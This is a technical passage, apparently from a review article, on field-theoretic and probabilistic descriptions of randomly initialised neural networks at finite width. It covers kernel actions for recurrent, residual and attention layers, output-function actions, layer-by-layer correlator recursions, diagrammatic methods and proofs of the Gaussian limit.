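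The infinite-width theory can be inaccurate even for wide recurrent networks when σ_w² is close to 2, where the ReLU kernel becomes unstable. In simulated networks with widths between 1,000 and 10,000, σ_w² = 1.73 and no biases, the correlation between time steps did not decay with their separation. Individual neurons fluctuated around their own nonzero values. The effect shrank as the networks widened. Segadlo and colleagues attribute it to the fixed weight matrix, which can amplify the same fluctuation at every step.

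### Recurrent networks driven by noise

Neuroscientists use random recurrent networks as models of brain circuits, where the input includes noise and the quantity of interest is often the correlation between neurons. Mato and colleagues studied the extreme in which the noise changes so slowly that the network reaches an equilibrium, h = Wφ(h) + ξ, with an independent ξ_i of variance D for each neuron. Their collective variable is

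ρ_ab = (1/n) Σ_i φ(h_i^a) φ(h_i^b),

where a and b label copies of the network with the same weights and different noise. The covariance of a neuron's states in the two copies is σ_w²ρ_ab, plus D if a = b. This is the kernel again, with noise that the copies do not share in place of biases that they do.

In this problem, fluctuations determine the main result even in a very large network. The participation dimension measures the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. It is (Σλ_k)²/Σλ_k², where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the n neurons, and it equals n if all eigenvalues are the same and 1 if only one is nonzero. The denominator is also the sum of the squares of all n² matrix entries. A typical off-diagonal entry has a square of order 1/n, but there are about n² such entries, so their squares sum to order n, as do those of the diagonal entries.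 When φ is odd, ρ_ab is zero at the saddle point for two different copies, so the off-diagonal squares come entirely from fluctuations of ρ_ab.

A linear network of n neurons has a participation dimension of n(1 − σ_w²)², which is 250 for 1,000 neurons at σ_w² = ½. As a fraction of n, the dimension falls to zero as σ_w² approaches 1, where the network becomes unstable. Mato and colleagues show that activation functions that grow more slowly than linearly can remove the instability and keep this fraction positive. Their simulations agree closely with the theory.

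Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026), in *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, let the noise vary in time. The collective variable is then a correlation function of two times. In a stationary state it depends only on the lag t, and the saddle point gives

c(t) − τ² c″(t) = σ_w² ⟨φ(h(t)) φ(h(0))⟩ + G_ξ(t),

where c is the autocorrelation of a neuron's state, τ its time constant and G_ξ the autocorrelation of the noise. Earlier theories mostly took noise without any memory, whereas this equation allows any correlation time.

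The follow-up also shows that local instability and chaos can have different thresholds. A network is locally unstable if the equation linearised around its momentary state has a growing solution, and it is chaotic if two copies with the same noise history keep moving apart. In the stability calculation for two copies, local instability corresponds to a potential that dips below zero, while chaos requires a state of negative energy. A shallow dip may not contain such a state, so the network can be locally unstable while the copies still converge. The width of this intermediate regime depends on the noise correlation time and on how fast φ grows, and the two thresholds coincide when the random input is static.

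Static input also lets the network's own correlation time τ_corr diverge at the edge of chaos. Noise with a finite correlation time caps τ_corr at a value proportional to 1/√D_0, where D_0 is the integrated noise strength. The participation dimension at zero frequency is n(τ/τ_corr)⁴, which reduces to the formula above in the linear network, where τ_corr = τ/√(1 − σ_w²). Noise a hundred times weaker therefore makes the maximum correlation time ten times longer and the minimum dimension 10,000 times smaller. Simulations support these large-network predictions but show appreciable finite-size effects.

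### Residual networks: the Gaussian variable is the increment

A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, and most large modern networks have this structure. Kawase and Ota study a simple fully connected version,

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + ε u_ℓ, with u_ℓ = W_ℓ φ(h_ℓ) + b_ℓ,

where ε is small and every block has its own weights. Given h_ℓ, the increments u_ℓ of the n neurons are independent Gaussian vectors, with one component for each input. Their covariance is the familiar kernel C_{ℓ+1}(α,β). This law is exact at any width and includes the ReLU. The pre-activation h_{ℓ+1} itself is Gaussian around the value that the neuron already had.

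The next step is to follow the empirical kernel, the layer average of the products of pre-activations. For one input it is q_ℓ = (1/n) Σ_i h_{ℓ,i}², and squaring the update gives

q_{ℓ+1} = q_ℓ + (2ε/n) Σ_i h_{ℓ,i} u_{ℓ,i} + (ε²/n) Σ_i u_{ℓ,i}².

Given h_ℓ, the middle term has mean zero and variance 4ε²q_ℓC_{ℓ+1}/n, and the last term has mean ε²C_{ℓ+1}. The kernel therefore increases by ε²C_{ℓ+1} per block on average. Since this drift is proportional to ε², the natural measure of depth is t = ε²ℓ.

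The next value of q depends on the layer average of φ(h)², which the current q, the average of h², does not determine by itself. For example, if φ is the hyperbolic tangent and q = 1, the average of tanh² is 0.58 when every pre-activation is +1 or −1, 0.23 when a quarter of them are ±2 and the rest are zero, and 0.39 when they follow a Gaussian distribution. At infinite width the distribution across neurons is Gaussian, so q does determine the average, and the mean kernel follows the equation dq/dt = σ_b² + σ_w²M(q), where M(q) is the Gaussian average of φ². At finite width the distribution departs slightly from a Gaussian. The details of this distribution persist from layer to layer in a residual network, but are lost in a feedforward network because it redraws all its pre-activations in the next layer.

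The five-step derivation still gives an exact action for the kernels, with one kernel C_ℓ and one conjugate kernel per block, as in a feedforward network. But the logarithm contains an average over the whole path of one neuron, and the path's increments are independent Gaussians with variances ε²C_ℓ. As in a recurrent network, this average doesn't split into one factor per layer, so the kernels no longer form a Markov chain.

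### How well the kernel alone does

Kawase and Ota tested a theory that keeps only the empirical kernel and replaces the layer average of φφ with its Gaussian value. Their main simulation used five million tanh networks, each with width 64 and 800 blocks, with ε = 0.05, σ_w² = 2, no biases and four inputs. The diagonal entries of the kernel started at 2 and grew to about 4.4.

The theory predicted the mean kernel accurately at every depth. It predicted the kernel's covariance to within a few percent, with an error that grew with depth. This error is in the coefficient of 1/n, and extrapolation from widths between 32 and 256 showed that it persists in wide networks. It comes almost entirely from the part of the layer average of φφ that the empirical kernel does not determine. In matched networks without the residual connection, the corresponding error was zero within the uncertainty. This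 supports the explanation that the error arises because neurons retain information about their earlier states, at least for the simplified networks and parameters tested.

The theory overestimated the small shift of the mean kernel by about a factor of two. For a diagonal entry, n times the shift was −0.45 in the simulations and −1.03 in the theory. Part of the discrepancy is already visible at the first block, where the pre-activations are independent Gaussian draws, so the average of φ² has exactly its infinite-width mean and there is no shift. The kernel-only theory instead uses M(q), where q is the mean square of the same finite sample. Because q varies between samples and M is curved, the theory predicts a shift that doesn't exist. Subtracting this spurious term at every block removes 60% of the error over depth for the diagonal entry and 22% for an off-diagonal one, but it overcorrects,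 and the diagonal prediction at the end becomes −0.15.

As in the feedforward tanh network, the shift is far smaller than the variation between networks. At width 64, the shift lowers the diagonal entry by 0.007, while the standard deviation across networks is about 0.87, a fifth of the kernel.

For tanh and a single input, Kawase and Ota extend the theory with further collective variables. These are layer averages of Hermite polynomials in x, such as x⁴ − 6x² + 3, where x is a pre-activation divided by its infinite-width standard deviation. The averages are zero for a standard Gaussian, so each one measures a particular departure of the layer from a Gaussian. The polynomial x² − 1 recovers the kernel q. To leading order, a block that raises the kernel from q to q⁺ multiplies the average of the degree-k polynomial by (q/q⁺)^{k/2}. Over all 800 blocks, the kernel grows from 2 to 4.4 and about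 a fifth of an initial degree-4 departure remains. Without the residual connection, none of it would remain after a single layer.

| At the last block, one input | Kernel only | With Hermite averages | Simulations extrapolated to infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| n × variance of q | 47.72 | 48.40 | 48.44 or 48.52 |
| n × shift of the mean of q | −1.03 | −0.452 | −0.450 or −0.453 |

The two extrapolated values come from linear and quadratic fits in 1/n. The extension reduces the error of the variance by 93% or 85%, depending on the fit. That error was only about 1.5% without the extension, so the correction of the mean shift is the more substantial gain. The equations contain no fitted parameters, and their results are stable when polynomials beyond about degree 60 are added.

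For tanh, polynomials of even degree are enough, because its square is an even function. Kawase and Ota also tried softplus, a smooth function that approaches the ReLU, and found that the kernel-only covariance clearly failed. Odd polynomials accounted for 23% to 28% of the coupling between the layer average of φ² and the kernel, and including them reduced the error by about 97%. No such theory exists yet for the ReLU itself, because its second derivative is concentrated at a single point. The theory has also not been extended to several inputs or to normalisation layers, which standard residual networks contain.

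### Attention: scores that remain random

Attention is the operation that lets a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, combine information from different positions in a text. The input is a sequence of tokens, each a list x_i of n numbers. Three weight matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is

s_ij = (query_i · key_j)/√n.

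A softmax function turns the scores s_i1, s_i2, … into positive weights a_i1, a_i2, … that add up to 1. The output at position i is the average of the values with these weights. An attention head is one such set of matrices. Most layers have several heads, and another weight matrix combines their outputs.

The kernel now needs position indices, as it does in a convolutional network. With C_ij = x_i·x_j/n and query and key weights of variance 1/n, the scores of a wide layer are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

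⟨s_ij s_kl⟩ = C_ik C_jl.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) derive this formula in *Infinite attention*, and *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses it for infinitely wide transformers. Nothing in the formula shrinks as n grows. A kernel entry settles to a fixed value because it is an average over n neurons, but a score is a sum of n terms with random signs divided by √n, so its variance stays of order one. In the action, the term for the scores has no prefactor n, so no saddle point fixes their values. The scores therefore have to stay in the theory as separate collective variables, one for each head and each pair of positions.

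All n components of the output use the same scores, so widening the layer does not average out the scores' randomness. Take two perpendicular tokens with C_11 = C_22 = 1 and one head. If the first token gives weight a to itself and 1 − a to the other, its output is Gaussian with variance a² + (1 − a)², which lies between ½ and 1 depending on the scores. Averaging over the scores gives an excess kurtosis of 0.12 for any large n. A linear network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons has the same excess kurtosis, but it falls to zero as that layer widens. Larger inputs give larger scores and a stronger effect. In simulations at n = 1,000, Hron and colleagues found that the outputs of a single head deviated clearly from a Gaussian, while those of 100 heads did not.

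The number of heads can take over the role of the width. Given the scores, the output variance is an average over H independent heads, so its own variance is proportional to 1/H. The excess kurtosis in the example becomes 0.12/H. Hron and colleagues prove that the outputs become a Gaussian process when both the width and the number of heads go to infinity, with the kernel

C^out_ij = Σ_{k,l} ⟨a_ik a_jl⟩ C_kl.

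The average over the softmax weights has no closed form. If we use the raw scores instead of the softmax weights, the output kernel is C_ij times the sum of the squares of all entries of the input kernel C, so for a single sequence this form of attention only rescales the input kernel.

Dividing the scores by n instead of √n also gives a Gaussian limit. With independent query and key weights, all scores then tend to zero, so the attention weights become equal and attention simply averages over the sequence. Using the same weight matrix for queries and keys avoids this, because the scores then tend to the fixed values C_ij. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) treats attention with the 1/n scaling and notes that the usual 1/√n would require a quantitative central limit theorem for the scores.

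Transformers in practice use the 1/√n scaling and typically have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the width. For this case, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) prove in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* that the scores converge to the Gaussian variables above, which are independent of the limiting values, and that the outputs are Gaussian given the scores. The infinite-width limit is therefore a mixture of Gaussians for any finite number of heads, and simulations at finite width agree with it. The theorem covers one attention layer. In a deeper transformer, the next attention layer would receive a kernel that is still random at infinite width, so its scores would be Gaussian only given the scores in the previous layer.

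## Other field theories of neural networks

The kernel action keeps a few layer averages and integrates out everything else. Other field theories of random networks keep the output function, the pre-activations of one layer, or the weights. These theories can describe the same networks, so any quantity calculated with two of them must have the same value, but which quantities are easy to calculate depends on the theory.

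### Fitting an action to the outputs

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, work with the output f(x) itself, as a function on a continuous space of inputs. They begin with the action of the infinite-width Gaussian process and add the simplest interactions a physicist would try:

S[f] = −½ ∫∫ f(x) K⁻¹(x,x′) f(x′) dx dx′ − λ ∫ f(x)⁴ dx − μ ∫ f(x)⁶ dx.

Here K is the infinite-width kernel of the outputs. (The original paper writes exp(−S).) Odd powers of f are absent because f and −f are equally likely. Measurements on simulated networks fix the unknown couplings λ and μ. Particle physicists often use this strategy when they can't derive an action.

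The experiments used networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. The activation function was a ReLU, an error function, or an exponential divided by a factor that makes the kernel depend only on the distance between two inputs. Halverson and colleagues call the last of these networks Gauss-net. At each of ten widths n between 2 and 1,000, they drew ten million networks, in 100 batches of 100,000, and evaluated them on six inputs. The average product of two outputs matched the infinite-width kernel, as it must with one hidden layer. The average products of four and six outputs deviated from the Gaussian prediction by an amount proportional to 1/n, until the deviation was too small to distinguish from noise. For the ReLU network, the exact relative deviation of the fourth moment is 5/n. With a batch of 100,000 networks, the estimate of that moment has an error of about 1%,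 so the deviation should become hard to detect near width 500.

*NN-QFT Correspondence* (Halverson, 2020) measures λ from the four-point function and uses it to predict the six-point function. It reports that the quartic correction brings the prediction closer to the experimental result. It concludes that a single number describes the departure from a Gaussian to an excellent approximation, and that a model with three parameters is unnecessary.

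This is less surprising than it sounds, because of the choice of inputs. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = x f(1) for every positive x, and all six of its inputs were positive. Its six outputs are therefore multiples of one random number. For the other two networks, all six inputs lay within 0.02 of one another, which gives the outputs correlations of about 0.9999. So each experiment measured the distribution of what is nearly a single random variable, and to order 1/n the only non-Gaussian parameter of such a distribution is its fourth cumulant. (Halverson and colleagues explain that they chose inputs for which local terms, such as the integral of f⁴, describe the networks well.)

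The six-point prediction succeeds because the sixth cumulant shrinks faster with width than the fourth. In the ReLU network of width n, the sixth moment is 1 + 15/n + 44/n² times its Gaussian value. The 15/n term comes from the fourth cumulant and the 44/n² term from the sixth. With the fourth cumulant alone, the predicted factor is 1.150 at width 100, where the exact factor is 1.154. At width 10, the predicted factor is 2.5 and the exact factor is 2.94.

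The kernel of the ReLU network grows with x, so the integral over x diverges unless it stops at some largest input Λ, whose value is arbitrary. Matching the exact fourth cumulant gives λ = −12.5/(nΛ⁵), so doubling Λ means dividing λ by 32 to describe the same networks. Halverson and colleagues calculate this kind of dependence, which physicists call a renormalisation-group flow, and confirm it experimentally in some of their examples. The μ term is negligible in a wide network because the sixth cumulant is of order 1/n². Halverson and colleagues neglect it for a different reason, which is that μ falls faster than λ as Λ grows, as Λ⁻⁷ for the ReLU network. But the integral that multiplies μ grows as Λ⁷, so the term's contribution to the six-point function does not depend on Λ.

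Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary raise a more general objection in *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*. Physicists expect fields to interact only at the same point because of the structure of space, and they use distances to judge which couplings matter. A network's inputs can be anything, so neither practice may apply to networks.

### Deriving the couplings instead

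Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Field Theories*, remove the guesswork. They calculate the cumulants of the outputs from the distribution of the parameters and then work backwards to the action, using diagrams in which the cumulants serve as vertices. The leading quartic term is

(1/24) ∫ κ₄(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) g(x_1) g(x_2) g(x_3) g(x_4) dx_1 dx_2 dx_3 dx_4, with g(x) = ∫ K⁻¹(x,x′) f(x′) dx′.

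For a single input, it reduces to κ₄y⁴/(24C̄⁴). Since κ₄ = 3 Var C, this equals the term (Var C)y⁴/(8C̄⁴) derived earlier from the kernel action.

The coupling is now a function of four inputs, and the infinite-width kernel does not determine it. *Neural Network Field Theories* compares Gauss-net with a network whose activation function is a cosine with a random phase. The two have the same kernel and therefore the same Gaussian action, but their quartic terms differ. If both networks have an output variance of 1 and no output bias, and otherwise use the parameters of the 2020 experiments, n Var C is ½ at every input for the cosine network. For Gauss-net it is exp(4 + 4x²) − 1, which is about 54 at x = 0 and 2,980 at x = 1. A constant λ can therefore describe Gauss-net in a small neighbourhood of zero, where the experiments placed its inputs, but not along the whole line.

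The formula also needs the inverse kernel, which may not exist. For example, it does not exist for a one-dimensional ReLU network without biases, because every output is a multiple of x on each side of zero. The kernel action avoids this problem as long as it keeps the response fields of the outputs.

### Networks built to realise a physical theory

In the other programme called neural network field theory, researchers build networks to reproduce physical theories. The practical motivation is that a random network is easy to sample, whereas sampling a field from its action usually requires long Monte Carlo simulations.

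The standard building block is the cosine network. Each neuron contributes a wave with a random wavevector k and a random phase, and the sum of many waves is nearly Gaussian. To get a free field of mass m, one chooses the distribution of the wavevectors and the amplitudes of the waves so that the Fourier transform of the kernel is proportional to 1/(k² + m²), up to a cutoff Λ on the length of k.

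Interactions are harder to obtain because, at infinite width, independent neurons with finite variance always give a free theory. An interaction that survives the limit therefore has to come from neurons that depend on one another. Demirtas and colleagues create this dependence by multiplying the probability density of the parameters by exp(−(λ/24) ∫ f(x)⁴ dx), which gives φ⁴ theory, the textbook example of an interacting field (φ is its field here, not an activation function). The parameters are then no longer independent draws, and Demirtas and colleagues say it is unclear whether their network is easy to sample.

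Some theories also need discrete parameters. *Topological Effects in Neural Network Field Theory* (Ferko, Halverson and colleagues, 2026) studies a field in two dimensions whose value is an angle. Such a field can have vortices, points around which the angle makes a full turn. A sum of smooth waves cannot produce vortices, so the paper adds discrete random parameters that specify them. The enlarged network reproduces both phases of the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which correlations decay as a power of distance at low temperature and exponentially at high temperature.

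*Universality of Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) proves that a network with a countably infinite number of random parameters can represent any field theory with a non-negative probability measure. Ferko and Mutchler build on this proof in *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*. They point out that, formally, one random parameter is enough, because the digits of a single real number can encode infinitely many others. But evaluating that network would take infinitely many operations.

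For quantum mechanics, Ferko and Mutchler consider a finite network that is a sum of N fixed functions of time with random coefficients. No choice of the N functions can reproduce a quantum harmonic oscillator exactly. The covariance matrix of the network's values at N + 1 different times has rank at most N, so its determinant is zero, while the oscillator's matrix, with entries exp(−m|t − s|), has a positive determinant for any number of distinct times.

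In *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer*, Harvey (2026) proves a theorem about reflection positivity that also covers networks with random weights inside the activation function. Reflection positivity is the condition that allows one to construct a quantum theory with non-negative probabilities. It requires that, for any set of points on one side of a mirror plane, the matrix of covariances between the field at their mirror images and the field at the points themselves has no negative eigenvalue. For two points at distances t and s from the plane, on a line perpendicular to it, the kernel exp(−m|x − x′|) gives a covariance of exp(−m(t + s)) between one point and the mirror image of the other, and the determinant is zero, which is allowed. The Gaussian-shaped kernel exp(−½|x − x′|²) gives the determinant exp(−2t² − 2s²) − exp(−(t + s)²), which is negative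 whenever t and s differ. The cosine network with Gaussian weights therefore does not define a quantum theory, even at infinite width.

In two or more dimensions, Harvey shows that reflection positivity fails for every random function that has finite variance at each point and a continuous two-point function that does not change under shifts, rotations and reflections, unless the two-point function is constant. A quantum field's two-point function typically diverges at zero distance, while that of a network with finite variance is finite there. A network can avoid this result by giving up exact rotational symmetry or by letting its variance diverge in the infinite-width limit. If the variance diverges, a computer can calculate only averages of the field over small regions with a controlled error. In one dimension, a reflection-positive field can have finite variance, but Harvey proves that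 the cosine network still violates reflection positivity at every finite width.

Harvey objects to treating a finite network as only an approximate, low-energy theory because nothing would guarantee that the violation is confined to distances too short to matter.

The size of finite-width errors depends on a choice that the target theory leaves open. *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory*, by Zhang, notes that the free field fixes only the product of the density of wavevectors and the squared amplitude. One can take

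density ∝ (k² + m²)^{−1−α} and squared amplitude ∝ (k² + m²)^α

for any α, and the infinite-width theory stays the same. Earlier work had used α = −1. Zhang shows that α = 0, which gives every wave the same amplitude, minimises the finite-width part of the sampling error. In two dimensions, with Λ = 100m and a smooth cutoff, Zhang's formulas imply an excess kurtosis at a single point of −1.5/n for α = 0 and about 340/n for α = ±1. (A negative value is possible because the amplitudes are fixed. With Gaussian output weights the output would be a mixture of Gaussians, as in the networks considered earlier, and its excess kurtosis could not be negative.)

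Zhang tested the four-point function on 50 arrangements of four points, using 100 million networks at each of the widths 30, 50 and 100. With α = −1, the results were wrong by orders of magnitude at these widths. Extrapolating to infinite width removed the bias for every α tested, with the smallest uncertainties at α = 0, but it doesn't remove the noise. Measuring a four-point function at typical separation r takes at least about exp(4mr) networks, which is 160,000 at r = 3/m and 500 million at r = 5/m. Conventional lattice simulations have the same problem.

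None of these results restricts the kernel action, which describes a network's statistics without implying that they belong to a quantum field.

### One layer at a time

Roberts and Yaida also start from an action with unknown couplings, but theirs describes the pre-activations of a single layer on a finite set of inputs, and they calculate the couplings instead of fitting them. They first calculate the layer's two-point and four-point correlators from the statistics of the previous layer. Then they choose the quadratic and quartic couplings so that the action reproduces both correlators to first order in the quartic coupling, and move on to the next layer. Yaida had published a calculation of this kind in 2019.

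As in the renormalisation group, the couplings change step by step as one averages over more and more variables. Here the variables are the neurons of earlier layers, and depth takes the place of the length scale. This flow describes a real change from one layer to the next, whereas the flow with Λ above describes a change in the theorist's bookkeeping. (The lattice gauge formulation and the kernel theory of residual networks, both described earlier, proceed layer by layer too.)

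Banta and colleagues derive the flow with diagrams. Take two different neurons in layer ℓ, one on inputs α and β and the other on inputs γ and δ, and write their connected four-point correlator (the part that a Gaussian would lack) as V_ℓ(αβ;γδ)/n. For layers of equal width, and to leading order in 1/n,

V_{ℓ+1}(αβ;γδ) = σ_w⁴ [⟨φ_α φ_β φ_γ φ_δ⟩ − ⟨φ_α φ_β⟩⟨φ_γ φ_δ⟩] + Σ F_ℓ(αβ;α′β′) F_ℓ(γδ;γ′δ′) V_ℓ(α′β′;γ′δ′),

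where φ_α is short for φ(h(α)), the sum runs over the four primed inputs, and

F_ℓ(αβ;α′β′) = ½σ_w² ⟨∂²(φ_α φ_β)/∂h(α′)∂h(β′)⟩.

The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so V_1 = 0. Banta and colleagues report that the recursion agrees with those of Yaida and of Roberts and Yaida. They also derive recursions for the six-point and eight-point correlators and check them against an algebraic method of Hanin's.

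V_ℓ is n times the covariance of two kernel entries, so the kernel action should give the same values. One ReLU layer and a single input are enough for an explicit test. In the layer-by-layer theory, V_1 = 0 leaves only the first term:

V_2 = σ_w⁴ (⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²) = σ_w⁴ (3/2 − 1/4) C_1² = (5/4) σ_w⁴ C_1².

In the kernel action, the activation function enters through ln[½ + ½(1 − 2a)^{−1/2}], with a = σ_w² C̃ C_1. Its expansion is

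a/2 + (5/8)a² + (11/12)a³ + …

The coefficient of C̃² in a cumulant generating function is half the variance, so n Var C_2 = (5/4)σ_w⁴C_1², and the two theories agree. For a single output neuron, all three ways of pairing the four factors contribute, so the fourth cumulant is 3V_2/n = (15/4)σ_w⁴C_1²/n. With σ_w² = 2 and C_1 = 1, this is 15/n, or 0.15 at width 100, consistent with the kurtosis of 3.15 found earlier.

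The agreement extends to the next order. The cubic term gives the kernel a third cumulant of (11/2)σ_w⁶C_1³/n². In the layer-by-layer theory, the six-point correlator depends on the third cumulant of φ² for one neuron, which is (15/2 − 9/4 + 1/4)C_1³ = (11/2)C_1³.

The recursion gives the coefficients for any set of inputs without a saddle point or auxiliary fields. The kernel action contains the whole logarithm, so it also gives the probability of kernels far from typical, which cannot be obtained from any finite number of correlators.

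### What the ghosts cancel

As mentioned earlier, the ghosts of Banta and colleagues cancel terms proportional to the number of neurons. To see how, start with the density of a layer's pre-activations given the kernel, which for one input is

C^{−n/2} exp(−Σ_i h_i²/2C).

Write C = C̄(1 + u), where u has mean zero and a variance v of order 1/n. To first order in u, the exponent changes by ½u(Σ_i h_i²/C̄ − n), where the −n comes from the normalising factor C^{−n/2}. Averaging over u then produces, among other terms, the quartic term

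(v/8)(Σ_i h_i²/C̄ − n)².

In a typical draw, Σ_i h_i²/C̄ differs from n by about √(2n), so this term is of order one. Without the −n, it would be about vn²/8, which grows in proportion to the width, so an expansion in 1/n would fail.

The ghosts, which represent the normalising factor, are variables that change the sign of a product when two of them trade places. An ordinary Gaussian integral over two variables of variance C is proportional to C, while a Gaussian integral over a pair of ghosts ψ̄ and ψ is proportional to 1/C. A layer of n neurons therefore needs n/2 pairs. The quartic term becomes

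(v/8C̄²)(Σ_i h_i² − 2Σ_j ψ̄_jψ_j)²,

and the average of 2Σψ̄ψ is nC̄, exactly the average of Σh². In the language of diagrams, a closed loop sums over all the neurons of a layer and contributes a factor n, and a loop of ghosts with the opposite sign cancels it.

The cancellation must occur because signals travel only forwards. Integrating out the neurons of layer ℓ cannot change anything about layer ℓ−1, and an uncancelled loop would. Without ghosts or response fields, we have to integrate out all but a few neurons of the layer before expanding.

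### Does one condition make every correlator critical?

Banta and colleagues argue that a single condition controls how all correlators behave with depth. The array F maps a small disturbance of the two-point correlator in one layer to the resulting disturbance in the next, and k factors of F do the same for the 2k-point correlator. If F leaves every disturbance unchanged at the fixed point, no correlator approaches or moves away from that point exponentially with depth. They show that this condition holds for ReLU-like functions at their critical initialisation, and for functions like the hyperbolic tangent at σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0.

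This condition is stronger than the usual one for the edge of chaos. Because F is an array, even two nearby inputs require two of its multipliers to equal 1, one for signal strength and one for the difference between the two signals. The critical tanh network from the earlier table fails the condition because its multipliers are 0.39 and 1. Most of the critical line also fails it, and different correlators behave differently there.

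The ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases does satisfy the condition, and its exact moments provide a stricter test. Divided by its infinite-width value, the kernel has mean square (1 + 5/n)^L and mean cube (1 + 15/n + 44/n²)^L. When these moments are expanded in 1/n, every coefficient is a polynomial in L, as expected from the argument, but the full moments grow exponentially in L. At width 100, the mean square grows by 5% per layer and the mean cube by about 15%.

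No single value of σ_w makes all the moments of the kernel critical at finite width. If we reduce σ_w² at width 100 until the kernel's mean square stays constant, its mean shrinks by 2.4% per layer while its mean cube still grows by 7%. Banta and colleagues' argument is correct order by order in 1/n and useful as long as the depth is much smaller than the width.

### Diagrams over the weights

One can also apply Wick's theorem directly to the weights, as in the toy network with a linear hidden layer. Its output is y = Σ_j a_j b_j, where the first-layer weights b_j have variance 1 and the output weights a_j have variance 1/n. In ⟨y⁴⟩ there are three ways to pair the four a's and three ways to pair the four b's. In three of the nine combinations the two pairings match, which leaves two neuron labels free, and each term is n² × 1/n² = 1. In the other six, all four labels must be equal, and each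 term is n × 1/n² = 1/n. The total is 3 + 6/n, and subtracting the Gaussian value of 3 gives the fourth cumulant of 6/n found in the first section.

Each pairing can be drawn as a line in a diagram, and the power of n depends on the number of closed loops. Dyer and Gur-Ari used such diagrams in 2019 to find how quantities scale with the width, including quantities that involve gradients. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, note that this treatment gives the scaling but not the numerical coefficients.

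They supply these coefficients for the tangent kernel,

Θ(α,β) = Σ_μ (∂y(α)/∂θ_μ)(∂y(β)/∂θ_μ),

where the sum runs over all parameters. It measures how much a small training step on input β changes the output on input α. At infinite width it has a fixed value at initialisation, but in a finite network it varies between draws. It contains squares of the weights, so it isn't Gaussian even when the previous layer is known, and the derivation of Banta and colleagues no longer works. The lines in the new diagrams therefore stand for pre-activations and for fluctuations of the tangent kernel, not for weights. Guillen and colleagues sort the joint cumulants by the way their neuron labels pair up, and they prove that their rules hold to every order in 1/n. At first order, five arrays with four input labels each and two corrections to means describe all the statistics of pre-activations and tangent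 kernel.

They solved the recursions numerically for several inputs and compared them with sampled networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They averaged over a million networks for the output kernel and 100,000 for the tangent kernel. The corrected theory matched the samples at widths of about 20 and above. They also extended the criticality argument to the tangent kernel and confirmed it by sampling networks below, at and above the critical variance. This result also holds order by order in 1/n, so the limitation found above for the ReLU applies to it.

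For the ReLU, Guillen and colleagues prove that the mean of Θ(α,α) has no finite-width correction. A symmetry explains why. Changing the sign of every weight and bias that feeds a neuron reverses its pre-activation but leaves its contribution to the tangent kernel unchanged. The neuron is therefore active in exactly half the cases, whatever the size of that contribution, and the mean obeys the infinite-width recursion at any width. The argument fails for two different inputs because the probability that a neuron is active on both depends on the angle between them, which fluctuates. The off-diagonal entries therefore have corrections.

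The kernel action as derived earlier does not include the tangent kernel. Adding it would require further collective variables that contain the slopes φ′.

### The formulations side by side

| Theory | Variables | Expansion | Best use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel action | Kernels and conjugate kernels of all layers | 1/n around a saddle point; exact before that | All layers at once, rare events, recurrent networks | Complex integrand; other architectures need new variables |
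| Output action | Output function f(x) | 1/n, or a coupling between neurons | Networks built to realise physical theories | Non-local couplings; needs the inverse kernel |
| Layer-by-layer theory | Pre-activations of one layer, with or without ghosts | 1/n in each layer, L/n at criticality | Explicit recursions for low-order correlators | Says little about rare events |
| Diagrams over weights | Individual weights | 1/n | Powers of n, including for gradients | Usually no coefficients |
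| Tangent-kernel diagrams | Pre-activations and tangent kernel | 1/n | Statistics of gradients at initialisation | Many coupled recursions |

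## Results from probability theory

Probability theorists have studied the network prior directly, without an action. Their theorems bound the error of the large-width approximations for specified activation functions and weight distributions.

### Proofs of the Gaussian limit

Radford Neal proved the Gaussian limit for one hidden layer in 1994. The outputs on m inputs form the vector

y = b + Σ_j w_j φ(h_j),

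where w_j is the output weight of neuron j and h_j lists its pre-activations on the m inputs. The hidden neurons have separate weights and receive fixed inputs, so the n terms are independent and identically distributed. The ordinary central limit theorem applies.

That argument fails at the second hidden layer because two neurons there receive the same random activations. They are uncorrelated but not independent, like two outputs of a finite network. In 2018 two groups extended the result to deep networks. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives a kernel that no longer fluctuates. Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together and used a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution does not depend on their order.

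For Gaussian weights, the Markov chain of kernels gives a shorter proof, close to one that Hanin sketches. Suppose C_ℓ converges to its saddle-point value. Given C_ℓ, each entry of C_{ℓ+1} is an average of n independent terms, so its variance is of order 1/n, and its mean is a continuous function of C_ℓ. By Chebyshev's inequality, C_{ℓ+1} also converges. The first kernel isn't random, so C_{L+1} converges by induction. Given C_{L+1}, the outputs are exactly Gaussian, so their generating function with imaginary j is ⟨exp(−½ tᵀC_{L+1}t)⟩ for a real vector t. This converges to the generating function of a Gaussian with the saddle-point kernel.

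This proof uses independence only between neurons of the same layer, conditional on the previous kernel, where it holds exactly. If the weights are not Gaussian, the proof also needs a central limit theorem for a sum of independent weights with fixed coefficients φ(h_j), which requires that no single term dominate the sum. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on general weights, notes that most proofs for deep networks have to show that the neurons of a layer are nearly independent.

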